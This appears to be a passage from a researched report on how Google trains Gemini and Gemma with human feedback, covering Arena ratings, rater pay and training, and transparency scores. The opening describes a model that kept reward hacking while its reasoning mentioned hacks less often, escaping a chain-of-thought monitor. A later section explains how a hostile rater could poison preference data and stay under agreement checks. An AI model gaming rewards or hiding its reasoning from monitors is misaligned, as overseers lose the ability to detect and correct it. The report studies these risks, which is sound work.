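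In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that "direct thought pressure" had caused the decline. The comparison isolates the effect of penalising the reasoning, not the effect of human feedback, and it doesn't show whether the penalty changed how often the model cheated. Reward hacking often increases with longer training, so the 26% rise might have occurred without the penalty.

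Someone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning, and recognised every mention of a hack, would have caught about 89% of the hacks at the start of the run and about 64% by the end. They would also have seen far fewer suspicious words by the end, and could easily have concluded that the model had improved. Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

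Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes one cause of concealment, but a model may still be able to control its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning on request, not that it does so to hide something. Rauno Arike, replying to Cheng, called Gemini 3.1 Pro an outlier in several ways. This is another reason to be cautious about generalizing from the SFT study, which tested only Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model.

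### What votes on Arena measure

The Google DeepMind report on Gemma 4 calls visitors who vote on the public leaderboard Arena "human raters". Unlike the raters who supply training data, these visitors write their own prompts and follow no written guidelines.

Google's technical reports contain three comparisons between successive models.

| Comparison | Ratings | Gap | Predicted win rate of the newer model |
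|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 27B, March 2025 | 1,338 and 1,220 | 118 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in *Gemini 2.5* | only the gap matters here | 122 | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B, in the Gemma 4 report | 1,451 and 1,366 | 85 | 62% |

The win rates follow from Arena's version of the Bradley-Terry formula. For the first row:

P(Gemma 3 preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−118/400)) = 0.66

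Voters would therefore choose Gemma 3's answer over the older model's about two times in three, which is a clear improvement.

Ranks can make small differences look large. In the Gemma 4 report's table, Gemma 4 31B is in 43rd place, 57 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has 1,508. At that gap, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 58% of the time. The smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B is 18 places below the 31B model but only 13 points behind it, which predicts a win rate of 52% for the larger model.

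None of these gaps measures the effect of human feedback alone, because many other parts of training also changed between generations. Google could measure that effect by anonymously entering two versions of one model on Arena, one trained with the reward model and one without, but it has published no such test.

### Why ratings from different dates do not mix

Gemma 3 27B had 1,338 points in March 2025 and 1,366 in the Gemma 4 report's table more than a year later, although its published weights had not changed. If the 28-point difference were between two models, it would mean that voters preferred the higher-scoring one 54% of the time.

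This can happen because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between ratings. The site must set the overall level by convention, and that level can shift when the ratings are recalculated. The differences can also change, because new models join, old ones leave and visitors start asking about other things. A model that does well on short factual questions will fall relative to others if more visitors bring long programming tasks.

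In August 2024, Arena also introduced style control, which estimates how much the length and formatting of answers affect the votes and adjusts the ratings accordingly. It later made the adjusted ratings the default. This reduces the advantage of padded answers on the leaderboard, but older and newer ratings may measure slightly different things.

Comparing ratings from different dates would overstate Gemma's progress. Subtracting Gemma 3's March 2025 rating from Gemma 4's later one gives a lead of 113 points and a predicted win rate of 66%. The two ratings from the same table give 85 points and 62%. About a quarter of the 113-point lead would come from changes in the scale.

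### Tuning a model to the leaderboard

A rating is also less informative if developers have adjusted a model to please Arena's voters in particular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this criticism. Arena let some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only one score. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

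Part of the advantage of such testing is luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points above the true value, enough to turn an even match into a predicted win rate of 53%. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error. They would not remove the rest of the advantage, which arises when the versions differ in tone, length or formatting and the company picks the one that Arena's visitors like best. The votes then become a kind of training signal. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, and it has the same weakness, because it favours whatever the judges reward, including traits that other users may not want.

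Singh, Nan and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test the value of this data, they trained models with different proportions of it. The largest proportion raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The estimate of Google's share shows that Google had the opportunity to train Gemini or Gemma on Arena data, but does not show that it did.

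Arena's operators disputed the paper. They replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that a company was not treated unfairly because another chose to submit more versions. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. They pointed out that the increase in the training experiment did not come from human votes, because a language model judges Arena-Hard. This objection is partly sound. The experiment shows that training on Arena prompts helps a model on similar prompts with an automatic judge, but the gain with human voters could be smaller. The reply about equal access is less convincing, because a small laboratory may be allowed to test 27 versions but be unable to afford to train them.

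Gemma 2's training overlapped with this kind of test, because some of its prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Arena's own site. Visitors had written them in 2023, about a year before Gemma 2's release. Prompts alone don't show which answers voters preferred, but training on them should improve a model's answers to similar requests later. This is a legitimate aim for a chat assistant, since such prompts resemble real use more closely than exam questions do. But the overlap makes Gemma 2's rating a better guide to how the model handles Arena visitors' requests than to how it handles other requests, such as a clerk's questions about an insurance form.

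The prompts do not easily explain Gemma 3's 118-point lead, because Gemma 2 was already trained on them. They could explain part of it only if Google DeepMind used more of them, or newer ones, for Gemma 3. The company has not disclosed where Gemma 3's prompts came from.

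## What raters and outside auditors report

Google's technical reports treat raters' judgments as data and contain very little about the raters themselves. Some raters have described their work to journalists and to their union, and university researchers have scored Google on how much it discloses about its training data, including data that comes from people. Both kinds of evidence help in judging how reliable the ratings are likely to be and how much outsiders can check, but neither shows what went into any particular Gemini reward model.

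### Who rates the answers

Most public accounts come from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. The Alphabet Workers Union estimated that about 1,800 GlobalLogic employees were "doing rating, labeling and training" for Google's AI products, according to Eidelson (2025), *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. In 2023, workers at two other vendors, Appen and Accenture, reviewed answers from Google's chatbot Bard for as little as $14 an hour, according to Bloomberg interviews summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

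The broadest source is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that belongs to the Communications Workers of America. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. On the survey form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they told participants that one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power".

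People with complaints had more reason than others to answer such a survey. Because the respondents volunteered, the margin of error for a random sample of 160, about 8 points, does not apply. They also worked for 28 different vendors, and many had no connection to Google. The percentages therefore show that certain problems occur in this industry, but not how common they are among Gemini's raters. Statements by individual GlobalLogic workers are more relevant, though there are only a handful.

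One worker learned to judge a language model's answers for accuracy, tone, grammar and relevance. She enjoyed the work until her employer switched her to unrelated tasks that changed daily. Another worker checks facts all day. Others write prompts or rate answers about suicide and child abuse.

### Minutes per task

Many raters are given an average estimated time, a target for how long a task should take. In the survey, 69% had such targets, and more than half of them felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. The staffing firm Digitive supplies workers to GlobalLogic for Google projects. One of them reported having five minutes per fact-checking task and being closely monitored. Another recalled a manager of Google's rating projects warning that people would lose their jobs unless they worked faster.

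Speed can also affect pay. A worker who reviews YouTube videos for the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Telus pays only for a task's estimated time. Two other Telus workers reported earning about $14 an hour. At that rate, a task estimated at five minutes pays $1.17, and a rater who takes ten minutes to do it properly earns $7 an hour. This account concerns videos, not Gemini's answers, and none of the quoted GlobalLogic workers described the same rule. They did describe pressure to match their colleagues' speed, which also discourages raters from rechecking their work.

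### Questions outside a rater's field

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the internal guidelines for GlobalLogic's raters. Under the earlier guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for a prompt were to skip it. Under the new ones, they were told not to skip such prompts but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a consent form. One rater objected that skipping had been a way to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

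A Google spokesperson answered that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters would judge only what they understood. A rater who cannot check a legal argument, for example, can still notice that the answer is badly laid out. This defence is reasonable if Google keeps the notes and treats judgments of layout separately from judgments of accuracy, but Google has not disclosed whether it does.

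Some raters report too little training for their work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described getting almost no training and having to reach 97% accuracy, based on documents that did not cover many of the answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of workers regularly receive tasks they are not adequately trained for, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". About 46% said this happened at least several times a week, 37% said at least once a month, and 13% said never.

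An evaluator at Cynet, another of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, recalled a model recommending ginkgo to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements, and called the claim completely false. But the American Academy of Neurology concluded in a 2013 guideline that ginkgo probably improves such disorders, so a careful rater can mark down an answer that a specialist would partly defend.

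Andrew Lauzon, a union member and one of GlobalLogic's "super raters", told the media outlet More Perfect Union that raters were instructed to ask Gemini when they did not know something, and to move on after five minutes rather than spend an hour on independent research. If this was common practice, some of the human ratings were partly based on Gemini's output.

### Evaluation or training?

Google told Engadget that raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. By that account, the December 2024 guidelines concern evaluation. But the word "directly" means the statement does not rule out training, since comparisons used to train a reward model also affect the assistant only indirectly, through the reward model's scores. Google was also speaking about raters across many of its products. The Gemini Team has reported training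 reward models on people's preferences, so Google does train on some ratings. The simplest reading that fits both statements is that Google collects some ratings for testing and others for training, possibly from the same vendors.

| Account | Work described | Use of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic guidelines, December 2024 | rating Gemini's answers | evaluation, according to Google |
| the union's legal complaint, February 2025 | "rating, labeling and training" | includes training, according to the union |
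| a Telus rater, 2025 | comparing two versions of Google Search | evaluation of search, not Gemini |
| GlobalLogic workers in the survey report, 2025 | fact-checking, judging tone, writing prompts | not specified, though some call it training |

AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe RLHF as one of data workers' jobs, but they do not connect it to a particular Google model. Raters have no obvious way to find out whether the preferences they submit will be used for training. The accounts therefore include no confirmed case in which a named vendor's ratings trained a Gemini reward model.

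### How these problems would affect a reward model

If Google did use such ratings for training, haste and missing expertise would damage the reward model in different ways. A rater who runs out of time may choose almost at random. For example, careful raters might prefer the accurate answer in a pair 90% of the time. If half the raters are too rushed to read properly and choose at random, the overall share preferring the accurate answer falls to 70%. The difference between the two answers' reward scores that best fits the ratings then shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.85.

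The accurate answer still scores higher, but the policy learns the preference less strongly. If the policy is equally likely to write either answer at the start and trains with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.5, it will write the accurate one about 84% of the time, compared with 99% under the careful raters' scores. Because the ranking is still right, developers could compensate with a weaker penalty, but the policy would then also learn any errors elsewhere in the scores more strongly.

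Missing expertise is harder to correct because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose specialists choose a plain, correct answer to a medical question over a neatly organised wrong one 90% of the time, while other raters, who can judge only the presentation, choose it 35% of the time. Once non-specialists supply more than about 73% of the comparisons, the wrong answer gets the higher score. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would only make the wrong ranking more certain, and averaging several reward models would not help. Haste can have the same effect if rushed raters rely on length or a confident tone instead of choosing at random.

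Raters who ask Gemini for a verdict would weaken a safeguard that Google may be using, which is to keep only the records on which raters and a language model agree. In the earlier filtering example, under 3% of the records kept this way were wrong. If half the raters copy the model's verdict, they agree with it even when it is wrong, and the share rises to about 7%. The filter would also seem to work better, because it would reject fewer records.

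Ratings used only for evaluation would not train the model to make these errors. But engineers who use them to choose between two versions could still pick the one with more polished mistakes.

### Pay, layoffs and the living wage

The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, addressed to executives at GlobalLogic and Google, reports pay figures from an employee-run survey. Generalist raters who had not been promoted earned an average of $17.47 an hour, with a range of $16.00 to $19.57. Super raters averaged $21.85, with a range of $20 to $30. The letter does not give the number of respondents and was written to win higher pay, but GlobalLogic could easily refute such narrow ranges if they were wrong. *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested* (Alba, 2023) reported a raise to as much as $15 an hour for a different group, the raters of Google's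 search results and advertisements.

Unpaid leave considerably reduces what workers earn at these rates. In the same survey, 82.5% of respondents had no paid time off and 65.1% had no holiday pay. Some workers lost six days' pay in six weeks around the end of 2024, or a fifth of their income for that period if they normally worked five days a week.

The raters also complained about layoffs without warning and about learning late whether their contracts would continue. In the wider survey, respondents had typically spent a year with their employer. High turnover could also affect the ratings, because new raters need time to learn the guidelines and may apply them differently from the raters they replace.

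Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions and lost his job in February 2025. The union filed a complaint with the US National Labor Relations Board, alleging that GlobalLogic had unlawfully restricted talk about wages and fired Levario for starting it. Google told Eidelson that these workers were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. Google also said it chooses suppliers carefully and audits whether they follow its code of conduct.

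Google has nonetheless set some conditions for this kind of work. Besides the living-wage requirement in the Gemini 1.0 report, it developed five steps for data enrichment, the labeling and rating of data by people. The steps followed a white paper by the Partnership on AI, an organisation that publishes guidance on responsible AI. Google told Stanford CRFM that it first tried the resulting policies on a few projects and later extended them to the wider organisation. The workers' accounts are relevant to each of the five steps.

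| Google's step | What workers reported |
|---|---|
| pay everyone above the local living wage | average pay of $17.47 an hour for generalist raters at GlobalLogic |
| run a pilot before starting a project | three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession (a fact-checker in Florida, client not named) |
| choose suitable workers for the task | guidelines against skipping specialised prompts |
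| provide verified instructions or training materials | documents that did not cover many of the answers |
| communicate clearly and regularly | layoffs without warning |

These reports don't establish that Google broke its own rules. The letter does not compare the $17.47 pay with any local living wage, which depends on rents and on how many people a worker supports. The guidelines also allow for instructions that turn out to be poor. The strongest conflict is with the third step, because it rests on the text of the guidelines rather than one person's experience, though Google can still reply that a generalist is suited to judging style. The results of Google's supplier audits, if published, would be stronger evidence than either side's general statements.

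### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what developers of large general-purpose models disclose. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on how a company builds its model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it. Google wrote its own answers, and the researchers compared each one with a written standard and let the company clarify or add to its disclosures.

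The Index scores companies on what they disclose about their practices, not on the practices themselves. To earn the point for labor practices, a company has to state what it pays, name any country with at least a quarter of the workers and describe the protections they have. A company could earn the point even if it disclosed that it paid badly or that it did not know its data workers' conditions. A zero therefore does not mean that the researchers found poor treatment, and they may not have inspected a workplace before awarding a point.

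| | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google model | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 |
| Indicators | the original 100 from 2023 | a revised set of 100 |
| Questions about data workers | a separate group, including one on wages | part of a larger group on acquiring data |
| Average score of all companies | 58 | 41 |
| Google's score | 47 | 41 |

The indicators changed between editions, so Google's six-point loss is not a count of facts it stopped disclosing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology changed, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that the researchers made several of them stricter. For example, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, asked whether a developer discloses what it pays for data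 labor. In 2025, a developer had to disclose locations and protections as well as pay to earn the same point. The set of companies also changed, which affects the average.

Some of the decline may still be real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, which led British lawmakers to question whether the company had kept its public commitments. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the 2025 edition, took a job at Google in October 2025, a possible conflict of interest. The team had finalised the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

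### What Google answered about people and about models

For Gemini 2.5, Google earned 5 of the 20 points for acquiring, processing and describing training data. Its answers about people had the opposite result from its answers about synthetic data, which models generate.

| Indicator | Score | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of new human-generated data | 0 | withheld for safety and security reasons |
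| Instructions to workers | 0 | a general commitment to provide verified instructions |
| Labor practices | 0 | the five steps for data enrichment |
| Sources of synthetic data | 1 | current and earlier models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families |
| Purpose of synthetic data | 1 | adversarial prompts, revised answers, and prompts and sampled answers for reward modeling |

Outsiders can learn which families of models generated synthetic data for Gemini 2.5, but not which companies employed the people who judged its answers. The standards for the two disclosures were similar. Google earned one point by naming the model families, and Stanford CRFM suggested that an answer citing an internal team and a named vendor would be enough for the other. The researchers also wanted the text of the instructions that workers receive, but Google supplied only its policy that workers should receive instructions.

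### Does the security reason cover rater pay?

Google argued that detailed information about training data would give attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating it. The risk is plausible for text from the web. Attackers who know that a developer collects text from a certain forum can post misleading material there for the next model to train on, an attack called data poisoning.

An attacker could also corrupt preference data by taking a job as a rater and consistently preferring answers that, for example, recommend a particular product. Knowing the vendor's name would help the attacker apply, and knowing the instructions would help them pass quality checks. But everyone who works there already knows both, and news reports have named GlobalLogic for years. Secrecy may slow down an outsider, but it does little against a hostile rater, who is the main threat here. Google could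 also publish the general criteria and withhold the examples it uses to test raters.

Whether to publish the rate at which raters agree is harder to decide. If honest raters side with the majority 82% of the time, a hostile rater who reverses 5% of their choices will agree with it about 79% of the time. In a check of 100 comparisons, chance alone moves the figure by about 4 points, so the difference would be hard to notice. An attacker who knew the rate could estimate how many reversals would escape detection. But a rater could learn much the same from feedback on the job, and a rounded figure published after Google had replaced the model would be of little use in planning an attack.

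Security would be a weak reason to withhold information about pay and working conditions. An hourly rate, a list of countries and a description of sick leave don't reveal which answers raters saw or how they judged them. Raters have already published their wages, so disclosing low pay would not give attackers new information about whom to bribe. Google did not give a security reason for its answers on labor practices or instructions. It did give one for its answers on the sources of human data, public datasets and data from its own products. When asked about the overall size of its training data, it said only that it does not disclose this.

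Google may have other, ordinary business reasons for not publishing raters' pay and instructions. Vendors might charge more if they knew what their competitors received, and rivals could copy detailed rating instructions. Eidelson reported that, in disputes over contract staff for Google Help and YouTube Music, the labor board ruled that Alphabet had enough control over the workers to count as their employer. Alphabet was contesting this in court. Publishing the pay and instructions of GlobalLogic's raters could give the union evidence for a similar claim. Google has not given any of these reasons in its answers to the Index, so they are inferences.

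Wan and colleagues argue that outsiders need to know how AI companies operate in order to hold them to account and limit harm. For reward models, companies could provide much of this information without publishing the comparisons themselves. They could report the agreement rate, the typical time per comparison, and the share of specialised prompts judged by people without the relevant knowledge. Researchers could then estimate whether the errors worked through above are serious or negligible.

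IBM scored 95 points in the same edition, so a company can disclose far more than Google did. IBM is an imperfect comparison because it sells mainly to businesses and may rely less on paid raters for a consumer chatbot. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. That motive would explain the silence about rater pay better than the risk of an attack does.
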